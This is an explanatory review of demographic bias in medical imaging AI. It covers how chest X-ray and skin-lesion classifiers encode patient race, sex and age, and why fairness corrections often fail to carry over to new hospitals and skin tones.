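A network trained only to find disease may also pick up a patient's race, sex or age. Researchers usually test for this in four steps:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, without telling it anything about the patients.
2. Freeze the network and record its features, the list of numbers that it computes for each image just before the final score.
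3. Train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict race (or sex, or age group) from those features.
4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on held-out images. The higher it is, the more easily race can be read from the features.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applied this test to CheXzero, a model trained on Boston X-rays and their radiology reports. On 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group, its AUROC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists viewing the same images identified sex fairly well, age much less accurately and race barely better than guessing.

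A high value shows that the features contain the information, but not that the disease score depends on it. Similarly, a network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia model uses the hospital as a shortcut. The value also depends on the classifier in step 3, because a more flexible one can sometimes find information that logistic regression misses.

### Correcting the gaps in Boston

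Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, each to detect one of four labels (enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or "no finding"). They paired each label with each of four attributes (age, sex, race, or sex and race together) and trained every pair with six methods, using 12 settings per method and three random starts per setting.

| Method | What it changes in training |
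|---|---|
| ERM (empirical risk minimisation) | Nothing; this is ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all images |
| ReSample | Draws images so that every group appears equally often |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors |
| DANN | Removes information about the group from the features |
| CDANN | Does the same, but separately for images with and without the finding |
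| MA (moving average) | Averages the network's weights over many training steps, which has nothing to do with patient groups |

ReSample and GroupDRO are forms of reweighting. MIMIC-CXR has about four X-rays from White patients for every one from a Black patient, so a high error rate among Black patients adds little to the average error that ordinary training minimizes. If each Black patient's image counts four times as much, the two groups have equal weight in that average.

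DANN and CDANN use adversarial removal, which trains two networks against each other. One computes features from the image, and the other predicts the patient's group from those features. Training adjusts the features to make the group predictions worse while keeping the disease predictions accurate. If it works perfectly, the features no longer reveal the group.

Yang and colleagues measured underdiagnosis by the share of cases missed for the three diseases and by the false positive rate for "no finding". They compared women with men, Black patients with White patients, patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, and Black women with White men.

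With ordinary training, the largest gaps in Boston were between age groups. The share of enlarged hearts that the network missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients, and some age gaps were as large as 30 points. Networks that encoded more about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps. Among networks trained for "no finding", the correlation between the encoding of age and the age gap was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was 0.71 for race in networks trained for pleural effusion and 0.59 for sex in those trained for pneumothorax.

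The corrections worked on held-out Boston images. GroupDRO and DANN, for example, closed the age gap for enlarged hearts with about the same AUROC. But among the "no finding" networks, those with smaller gaps in error rate had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race, so a given score corresponded to different risks in different groups. The networks with smaller gaps in error rate also had lower F1 scores.

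### Testing the corrected models elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on five other collections: CheXpert, NIH, SIIM, PadChest and VinDr-CXR. Networks with a higher overall AUROC in Boston generally had a higher overall AUROC elsewhere too.

Fairness carried over much less reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the researchers correlated networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, so the fairest network in Boston would have been a good choice for other hospitals. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three others were between 0 and 0.5.

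Part of this may come from how the researchers combined hospitals. By default they merged the five outside collections into one test set. PadChest has far more patients over 80 than the NIH collection, so an age gap in the merged set is partly a difference between a Spanish hospital and an American one. Merging cannot explain the reversal for pneumothorax, because that comparison was by race and CheXpert, the only one of the five collections that records race, comes entirely from Stanford.

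A developer who has only source data still has to choose one network. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing, using only networks whose overall AUROC in Boston was close to that of the best ordinary network. They measured each rule's choice against an "oracle", the network with the smallest gap on the new collection. A rule's score was the difference between the two gaps there, so lower was better. If the rule's network had a gap of 7 points and the oracle had a gap of 4, the rule would score 3.

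Across 42 combinations of dataset, label and demographic attribute, choosing the network whose features revealed least about patients' groups gave smaller gaps on average at the new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at the new hospitals.

Yang and colleagues report a P-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the advantage of the low-encoding rule, which greatly overstates the evidence. They compared the two rules with a rank test, which cannot give a P-value nearly that small on two sets of 42 results, even if every result in one set is better than every result in the other. The P-value must come from the 1,000 random resamples they drew from their results, and drawing more would make it smaller without adding evidence. Repeated tests on the same five collections are also not independent.

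Only 8 of the 42 combinations involve race, and all 8 come from Stanford's CheXpert collection, so the evidence on race is more limited than the evidence overall. CheXpert supplies 16 of the combinations, the NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR collections supply 8 each, and SIIM, which has only the pneumothorax label, supplies 2.

### Why a fair model can become unfair

Some algebra shows how a gap can appear at a new hospital. Let W be women's error rate and M be men's, and use "source" and "new" for the two hospitals. The gap at the new hospital is W(new) − M(new). Adding and subtracting each sex's error rate at the source leaves the total unchanged:

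W(new) − M(new) = [W(source) − M(source)] + [W(new) − W(source)] − [M(new) − M(source)]

The gap between women's and men's error rates at the new hospital equals the gap at the source hospital, plus the change in women's error rate, minus the change in men's. A correction at the source hospital can shrink only the source gap. If the move changes both error rates by the same amount, the gap stays the same. Otherwise it changes, even if it was zero at the source hospital.

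Suppose a network wrongly calls 15% of ill women and 10% of ill men healthy at the source hospital. At a new hospital, the shift adds 1 percentage point for women and 5 for men, so the rates become 16% and 15% and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1. If a developer had corrected the network so that both rates were 12% at the source, and the shift had the same effect, the rates would become 13% and 17%, a gap of 4 points against men. The corrected network would then have a smaller gap than the uncorrected one at the source but a larger gap at the new hospital, which is how a negative correlation between the gaps at the two hospitals can arise.

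Yang and colleagues give a real example, a "no finding" network with ordinary training that they moved from Stanford to Boston.

| False positive rate for "no finding", percentage points | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at Stanford | | | −0.1 |
| Change on moving to Boston | +3.9 | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| Gap in Boston, from the rows above | | | 3.0 |
| Gap in Boston, as reported | | | 3.2 |

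The network labelled 39 more of every 1,000 ill women as healthy in Boston than at Stanford, and 8 more of every 1,000 ill men. It would have passed a fairness check at Stanford, where the gap between women and men was 0.1 points and not significant.

The figures do not quite add up in either the published paper or its preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). Rounding could explain the difference only if every figure were rounded by the largest possible amount. If the gap at Stanford were +0.1 instead of −0.1, the total would be exactly 3.2, so one of the signs may be wrong. The conclusion is the same either way, because nearly all of the gap comes from the larger rise among women.

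The algebra doesn't explain why women's error rate rose more. Stanford and Boston differ in many ways. For example, 10.0% of CheXpert images carry the "no finding" label, compared with 39.8% in MIMIC-CXR. That difference alone would not change the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. But Yang and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score separately for each collection, and that threshold usually falls when the label is more common. If they chose it that way in this example, a lower threshold could account for some of the rise in both sexes.

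The researchers repeated the calculation for more labels and attributes, and the unequal effect of the shift was a significant part of the gap in every case. They recommend that hospitals monitor results for each group after deployment rather than rely on a developer's assurance that the model was fair. The right remedy depends on the cause, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues, and no single correction suits every hospital.

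### A vision-language model tested in three countries

CheXzero learned from images and their reports, without disease labels, so in theory it should inherit fewer of the errors that people make when labelling. To check an image for pneumonia, for example, a doctor gives the model two sentences, "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has no pneumonia", and the model scores which one fits the image better.

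*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on labels in the usual way. On held-out images from MIMIC-CXR, the two had nearly the same AUROC for "no finding" (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the DenseNet), but CheXzero had consistently smaller subgroup gaps. On the Stanford, NIH, Spanish and Vietnamese collections, the DenseNet generally had the smaller gaps, so a hospital choosing between them on the MIMIC-CXR results would usually have picked the less fair model.

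The Spanish collection allowed a wider test, because doctors had labelled 39,053 of its images for a long list of findings. The researchers kept the 48 findings that had more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected with an AUROC of at least 0.7. The share of cases CheXzero missed differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45.

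Many of these gaps are based on few patients. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which had only 102 images. For tracheostomy tubes, which had 163 images, the model detected every case in one age group and none in the other. That result is much more likely to happen by chance if one group has only a few patients. The general pattern across 48 findings is stronger evidence than the gap for any single finding.

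In the main comparison, on 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate overall as three radiologists, but its rate of missed disease varied more across demographic groups than theirs did. If Black patients make up the same share of this set as of the whole Stanford collection (5.4%), about 36 of the X-rays are theirs, too few to measure a racial gap precisely for any one finding.

The researchers also tried adding the patient's demographic group to the sentence, as in "the female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

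### Whether encoding predicts unfairness

Newer work casts doubt on the link between encoding and unfairness that the low-encoding rule assumes. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for eight findings on RAD-DINO, a large network pretrained on chest X-rays. They kept RAD-DINO fixed and varied which of its 12 layers the classifiers used. The AUROC for recognising Black patients was 0.880 with only the early layers and 0.951 with only the late layers. Yet the early layers gave some of the largest performance gaps between racial groups. So did using every third layer, which encoded race strongly (0.946). Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must measure fairness for each task because they cannot infer it from encoding.

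This conflicts with the Boston results less than it seems to, because the two studies measured different gaps. Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC, which depends on ranking, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found racial gaps within hospitals in error rates but not in ranking, so a study of AUROC could easily miss such gaps.

Yang and colleagues included networks trained to remove demographic information, while Gupta and colleagues compared only a few designs on one collection. Neither correlation proves a cause, because networks that learned more from their training data may encode more about patients and have larger gaps for separate reasons.

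An experiment that changes the encoding directly is better evidence. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a mathematical transformation to remove from pretrained networks' features the information about race, sex and age that a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can detect. They trained small disease classifiers on CheXpert with and without this removal. The table gives the difference in underdiagnosis between each group and a reference group (patients aged 60 to 80 for age, White patients for race).

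| Underdiagnosis gap on CheXpert | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Erasure reduced the age gaps for both pretrained networks but lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. For patients under 40, the reduction was larger than chance would explain, though the margins of error rest on only three training runs. The change for Black patients could be due to chance. With BiomedCLIP, erasure also moved patients over 80 from slightly less underdiagnosis than the reference group (−0.027) to slightly more (+0.035).

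This supports the view that networks use the age information in their features when they call a patient healthy. It is weak evidence about new hospitals, because Askari and Golnari trained and tested on Stanford images. They also trained classifiers on the NIH images, without erasure, and describe the fairness results as different from those at Stanford. But underdiagnosis in the NIH images was 0.057 to 0.098 higher in patients aged 40 to 60 than in those aged 60 to 80, about the same gap as at Stanford.

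### Why removing demographic information can backfire

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that completely removing demographic information is the wrong goal because groups have different rates of disease. If a network's features have the same distribution in two groups, its scores do too, so it must call the same share of each group positive. When the groups' disease rates differ, some of those calls must be wrong.

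Suppose that 30% of younger patients and 10% of older patients are healthy, and that a network with no age information calls 20% of each group healthy. It must then miss at least 10 healthy patients in every 100 younger ones, and wrongly call at least 10 in every 100 older patients healthy. These error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups' true rates. Calling a different share of both groups healthy can move errors from one group to the other, but it can't bring the total below that difference.

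A less drastic approach makes the features look alike only among patients with the same diagnosis, so that ill women resemble ill men and healthy women resemble healthy men. This equalises sensitivity and the false positive rate between groups but still allows the share of positive predictions to differ. Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on CheXpert, after removing half the images of women with the disease to widen the difference between the sexes. The table gives their results for oedema.

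| Training | AUROC for oedema | AUROC for reading sex from the features | Gap in error rates | Gap in share of positive calls that are correct | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Features alike in all women and men | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Features alike among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

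Both kinds of removal reduced the gap in error rates but widened the gaps between the sexes in how trustworthy a positive result and the predicted risk were. The results for an enlarged heart were similar. On five non-medical datasets, such as credit records, making all features alike did more harm, lowering AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and increasing the gap in error rates in four of the five.

The calibration results agree with those from Boston, where the networks with smaller error gaps also had worse calibration gaps. The studies differ mainly in their advice. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing demographic information may be the key to models that stay fair elsewhere, while Parikh and colleagues recommend removing only what accurate prediction doesn't require. Parikh's group suspects that earlier methods helped because they removed only some of the information. That is plausible, since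 removing all of it is hard. After Askari and Golnari's erasure, a more flexible classifier could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUROC of 0.994.

Parikh and colleagues also show that a correction survives a change in disease prevalence alone if developers match the groups' features within each diagnosis, but not if they match only the overall features. A group's overall features are a mixture of those from its ill and healthy patients, in proportion to how common the disease is. If the disease becomes more common in one group, mixtures that matched at the source no longer match. In a test on non-medical data, as the groups' outcome rates moved apart, the gap in positive calls grew from 0.02 to 0.19 for models with matched mixtures. For models matched within each diagnosis, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

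DANN, which matches features overall, had the smallest average gap at the new hospitals, although by this reasoning CDANN, which matches them within each diagnosis, should transfer better. One reason may be that the guarantee covers only changes in how common the disease is. New scanners or different labelling rules can break both kinds of matching, and Boston differs from the other hospitals in more than prevalence.

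None of these 2026 experiments tested a corrected X-ray model at a new hospital. Studies that propose new correction methods often leave out this test too. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for instance, compares its method with GroupDRO, DANN and others only on CheXpert images.

### Race classifiers outside the United States

Removing racial information also assumes that the features that reveal race in the training data mean the same thing elsewhere. Bachina, Garin and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 conference abstract, using networks they had trained on American X-rays to recognise sex, age and race. On most of seven collections from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam, the AUROC stayed above 0.90 for sex and 0.80 for age. The race networks had an AUROC above 0.82 at American hospitals, but their predictions abroad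 were far from each country's racial makeup.

These collections do not record each patient's race, so the researchers compared the predictions with national censuses. This is a strong test for India, Japan, China and Vietnam, where over 99% of people would count as Asian under the US census definition, so almost any other prediction must be wrong. It is a weaker test for Brazil and Spain, where a hospital's patients may differ from the national population.

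The result does not contradict Gichoya and colleagues, whose main X-ray collections all came from American hospitals. A network can predict race reliably across the United States by using features that do not identify the same groups in other countries. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found a similar split in heart ultrasound, where networks that predicted age and sex worked across institutions but those that predicted race did not. It concluded that the race predictions came from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

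A developer who removes racial information using American labels may therefore remove features that have little to do with race in Hanoi or Alicante, and keep features that are related to race there. The tests of the Boston networks cannot show whether this happens, because their only evidence on race outside Boston comes from Stanford, which is also in the United States.

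## Skin disease classifiers and darker skin

Unlike an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or rash shows the patient's skin colour directly. Most public collections of skin images come mainly from light-skinned patients, so a network may be trained on few examples of a disease on darker skin. Hospitals can rarely check this because only 2.1% of the images in these collections have a label for skin type, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*.

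*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set to test for the problem. The set contains 656 photographs of skin lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff took the photographs from about six inches away, usually with a clinic smartphone. A biopsy confirmed every diagnosis, so the labels do not depend on a dermatologist's impression.

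The researchers recorded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Two dermatologists assigned each patient's type from clinic visit notes, the picture of the lesion, and a portrait photograph if there was one.

For each lesion on a patient of type V or VI, the researchers looked for one with the same diagnosis on a patient of type I or II. The two patients had to be the same sex and within ten years of each other in age. They also had to be diagnosed in the same three-year period, because phone cameras improve. If there was no such lesion, the researchers accepted a similar one that kept the ratio of malignant to benign images the same. This gave 208 images of light skin (49 malignant) and 207 of dark skin (48 malignant). The other 241 images, of types III and IV, were not matched.

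### Results for the three algorithms

The study tested three algorithms that classify a lesion as benign or malignant. ModelDerm is an online tool trained mostly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. The researchers trained the other two, mainly on images of white patients. DeepDerm follows a well-known 2017 design and uses a mixture of photographs and dermoscopy images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. HAM 10000, named after its training collection, uses only dermoscopy images. The researchers kept each algorithm's decision threshold from its original test.

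| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, original test | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, all DDI images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUROC, types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity, types I–II | 41% | 69% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, types V–VI | 12% | 23% | 6% |
| False positive rate, types I–II | 25% | 62% | 1% |
| False positive rate, types V–VI | 11% | 32% | 1% |

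Most of the performance gap was present on light skin alone, where AUROC was 0.20 to 0.29 below the original tests. A hospital with only light-skinned patients would therefore have seen a large loss too. The skin-tone gap, the difference between the two matched groups, was a further 0.09 to 0.15.

Several things could explain the overall loss. Doctors do not usually biopsy lesions that are obviously harmless, so the benign lesions in DDI are the ambiguous ones. The HAM 10000 network was not trained on smartphone photographs. DDI also includes rare diseases, and removing them raised AUROC to 0.74 for ModelDerm, 0.64 for DeepDerm and 0.71 for HAM 10000, still well below the original results. Losses of this size are not unusual in dermatology. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivities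 for each diagnosis) of 82.0%, which fell to 58.8% on more realistic images.

The skin-tone gap is harder to establish. Judging by the published confidence intervals, only the HAM 10000 network's gap in AUROC is larger than chance would readily explain. The gaps in sensitivity for ModelDerm and DeepDerm are far larger than chance would produce, but both algorithms also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin because they generally gave it lower scores, like the model that scored group B lower in the earlier example. A separate threshold for dark skin would not fix DeepDerm, though, because its AUROC on dark skin was no better than chance.

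### What else differs between the two groups

The matching kept the proportion of cancers the same, but not the kinds of cancer. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. Only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. The rest were rare ones such as mycosis fungoides (a lymphoma of the skin) and Kaposi sarcoma, which the algorithms had seldom or never seen in training. The published rates imply these counts:

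| Cancers caught | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm, common cancers | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 |
| ModelDerm, rare cancers | 1 of 7 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm, common cancers | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 |
| DeepDerm, rare cancers | 4 of 7 | 6 of 32 |

Direct standardisation, the reweighting method from the veterans example, can estimate how much the mix of cancers contributes to the sensitivity gap. If 42 of every 49 cancers on dark skin had been common types, ModelDerm would have caught about 22% of the cancers on dark skin instead of 12%, and DeepDerm about 29% instead of 23%. This adjustment removes roughly a third of ModelDerm's gap and a seventh of DeepDerm's. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 16 common cancers, but most of the gap seems to remain.

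The AUROC results are more mixed. Among common diseases, ModelDerm ranked lesions as well on dark skin as on light (0.70 and 0.68), while DeepDerm (0.55 and 0.64) and HAM 10000 (0.62 and 0.75) still did worse on dark skin. ModelDerm is also the one trained on many Asian patients, and Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that this greater diversity may have helped. However, its 0.70 is based on 16 cancers, with a margin of error from 0.57 to 0.82.

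Differences in cameras or hospitals are less likely explanations. All the photographs came from the same clinics, and three dermatologists who graded their quality found no significant difference between the light and dark groups. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, notes that DeepDerm's training data included Stanford images. DeepDerm did worse on images with rulers or pen marks, but those were less common on dark skin, so they cannot explain its gap.

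Referral could matter more. The researchers did not match patients by the cancer's stage or location on the body, and patients with dark skin tend to be diagnosed later. If doctors also wait for stronger signs before biopsying a lesion on dark skin, the benign images in the two groups will differ in difficulty.

The three dermatologists also judged each photograph as benign or malignant. By majority vote they caught 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. (The paper's text gives 72% and 59%, but only the table's figures, used here, fit the reported P-value.) Many developers label images by such a vote, so a network can score well on a test by copying the dermatologists' mistakes. Labels taken from radiologists' chest X-ray reports have the same problem.

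### Training on the diverse images

The researchers first tried three training methods meant to make models work equally well across groups, including GroupDRO and CDANN, which Yang and colleagues later tested on X-rays. DeepDerm's training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers treated each image source as a group. The gap did not shrink. With these methods, AUROC was 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin and 0.61 to 0.63 on light skin.

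Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new images, worked much better. The researchers used 60% of DDI for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they only had access to its outputs.

| AUROC | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
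|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap closed because the networks improved most on dark skin. However, the fine-tuning images added rare cancers and smartphone photographs as well as darker skin, and the rare cancers were mostly on dark skin. This was a held-out test on images from the same clinics as the training images, so the gap might reopen at another hospital. Each test split had only about ten cancers on dark skin.

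### Several shifts at once

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examines how a skin model's performance gaps between subgroups change from country to country. The researchers trained a network on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service, where dermatologists diagnose from photographs. The network used the photographs and the patient's age and sex to choose among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They then tested it on 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition was among the network's three highest-scoring conditions.

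| Top-3 accuracy, % | US (held-out test) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| Age 30 to 44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Age 45 to 64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| Age 65 to 89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

The gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point in the US, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. The gap between skin types did not widen from the US (6 points) to Colombia (5.5), though only 53 US cases and 131 Colombian ones involved skin of type V or VI.

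To find out why the age gap grew, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. Age and sex affect which disease a patient has and how the skin looks, and the disease affects the image. The researchers then asked which of these the clinic affects directly:

- the patients' age and sex (a population shift);
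- how common each disease is among patients of the same age and sex (a prevalence shift, or an annotation shift if the clinics label differently);
- the images of patients with the same age, sex and disease (an acquisition shift).

Older patients have different diseases from younger ones wherever they live, so the researchers adjusted for age and sex before comparing the two clinics' disease rates to answer the second question. They weighted each case by the inverse of how common its age and sex were at its own clinic. If women over 65 made up 10% of cases at one clinic and 20% at the other, each of their cases would get a weight of 10 at the first and 5 at the second. After weighting, both clinics have the same mix of ages and sexes, so any remaining difference in disease rates comes from something other than age or sex. For the third question, they also weighted by disease, and they compared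 the outputs of a network because whole images have too many pixels to compare one by one.

The patients, the frequency of conditions and the images had all changed in Colombia. Patients were older (a median age of 44 against 40), and three conditions differed in frequency even after weighting. Older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth, had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US. In Australia and New Zealand, 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency, and some labels came from biopsies instead of doctors' judgments.

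Each standard correction assumes that only one thing has changed between the two clinics. If only the age mix changes, a model with equal error rates across age groups at the first clinic will keep those rates at the second. If only disease rates change, and each disease looks the same in both places, developers can reweight the training data to match the new rates. If only the images change, aligning the features from the two clinics can help.

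Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the older patients at the source site have eczema, which a model recognises 95% of the time, and half have keratosis, which it recognises 80% of the time. Its accuracy for older patients is 87.5%. At a new clinic, 80% of older patients have keratosis and the rest have eczema, so accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%. If different cameras also reduce the model's accuracy on keratosis to 65%, its accuracy for older patients falls to 71%. Reweighting by disease addresses only the 4.5 points lost to the change in disease mix. It may increase the 12-point loss from the cameras, because it gives more weight to source images of keratosis that look unlike the local ones.

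The real data show the same problem. For seborrhoeic keratosis alone, accuracy differed by 4 points between age groups in the US and by 32 in Australia and New Zealand, where it rose with age. Because this comparison covers a single disease, the change in disease mix cannot be the whole explanation, although some of the groups are small. Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the training data did not help in Colombia either, where the age gap in top-1 accuracy (which counts only the network's first choice) was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 before.

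Schrouff and colleagues also tried a correction on a different model, which predicts long stays in intensive care from hospital records. They adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. The age gap in accuracy fell from 7 points to 0.8 on the source units but rose from 7 points to 11.4 on other intensive care units.

### Whether balanced training data removes the gaps

One remedy for missing patient groups is to include more of them in the training data. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) tested this for sex and age, but not skin tone, in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They took 35,884 dermoscopy images from the ISIC archive, a large public collection, and used an optimisation method to select training sets with exact proportions of each group. Seven sets ranged from all male to all female patients. Three more had different age mixes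 and equal numbers of images from men and women. Every set had equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions.

The researchers trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on each set: an ordinary one, one also trained to predict the patient's sex or age, and an adversarial one trained to remove that information from its features. They repeated this with five random selections, for 150 experiments in total, and tested on sets balanced by sex or age.

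For sex, the gaps mostly followed the training data. Networks trained mainly on men did better on men, and the ordinary network did about equally well on both sexes when the training set was balanced. But the ordinary network did better on women than on men only when the training set was all women, not when it was 95% women. Overall AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 for every mix. The adversarial network removed the gap only when most or all of the training patients were women.

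AUROC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and lowest for those over 80, whatever the age mix of the training set, even when 35% of training images came from patients over 80 and only 5% from those aged 50 or under. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin. Older patients may also have had different kinds of lesions, since the sets were balanced only by whether lesions were benign or malignant. The training set weighted toward older patients had 2,348 images, about half the 4,740 in the one weighted toward younger patients, which probably lowered the results of models trained on it.

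AUROC fell for all the networks on images from new places, and it fell more on the 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil than on the 1,011 dermoscopy images from Italy. On both sets, the gap between men and women depended less on the training mix. Patients aged 50 or under still had the best results in Brazil, while the Italian images had no age data. The study is exploratory, reports no significance tests, and shows the results for each group only as plots.

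Training set size may also matter. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 test in which Sies and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes for a commercial skin cancer network, although most of the network's more than 150,000 training images were from men.

### Newer tests by skin tone

Newer studies disagree about whether a skin-tone gap remains. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier results and found that AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reports 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, which are probably the same pooled figures. Networks that outline a lesion, often the step before classification, also do worse on darker skin. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial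 intelligence in medical imaging*, cite work by Benčević and colleagues that measured the overlap between a network's outline and the correct one, where 1 is perfect. The overlap was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a similar result for SkinGPT-4, a chatbot for skin disease. A dermatologist's accuracy ratings for its answers differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin.

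Other tests found no clear gap. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, now an old model) and three smartphone apps on 102 DDI images. On average, the four caught 43% of cancers on skin types I and II, 56% on types III and IV, and 41% on types V and VI. These differences could be due to chance, but with only 17 cancers in each group, the test could also have missed a large gap. A 2026 comparison of eight models also found no significant difference by skin type, again in small samples.

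Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,500 previously unseen cases from Stanford. They used regression to separate the effects of age, sex, skin type, disease and image quality. Only disease categories, not demographic factors, were linked to the model's errors. When they resampled the cases to match the diseases in the training data, top-3 accuracy rose from 74% to 84% on clinicians' photographs and from 71% to 79% on patients' own. But only 63 cases were of skin type V or VI, so an accuracy of 74% in that group would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. The reference diagnoses also came from a panel of dermatologists judging photographs, a method the Stanford study had shown to be less reliable on dark skin.

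In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) compared the two causes using four pretrained networks, each with a simple classifier on top. They measured balanced accuracy on familiar skin cancer images, then on SCIN, a collection of mostly non-cancerous conditions such as rashes. For skin tone, they took the difference between the best and worst of the three skin-type groups in the DDI images.

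| Network | Familiar cancer images | Unfamiliar conditions | Drop | Skin-tone gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 (everyday images) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone for every network. The table clearly supports this only for the network trained on skin cancer. For DINOv3, the skin-tone gap is slightly larger than the drop on unfamiliar diseases. The two columns also use different scales, because guessing scores 0.5 on the two-way DDI task and about 0.13 on the tasks with seven or eight categories.

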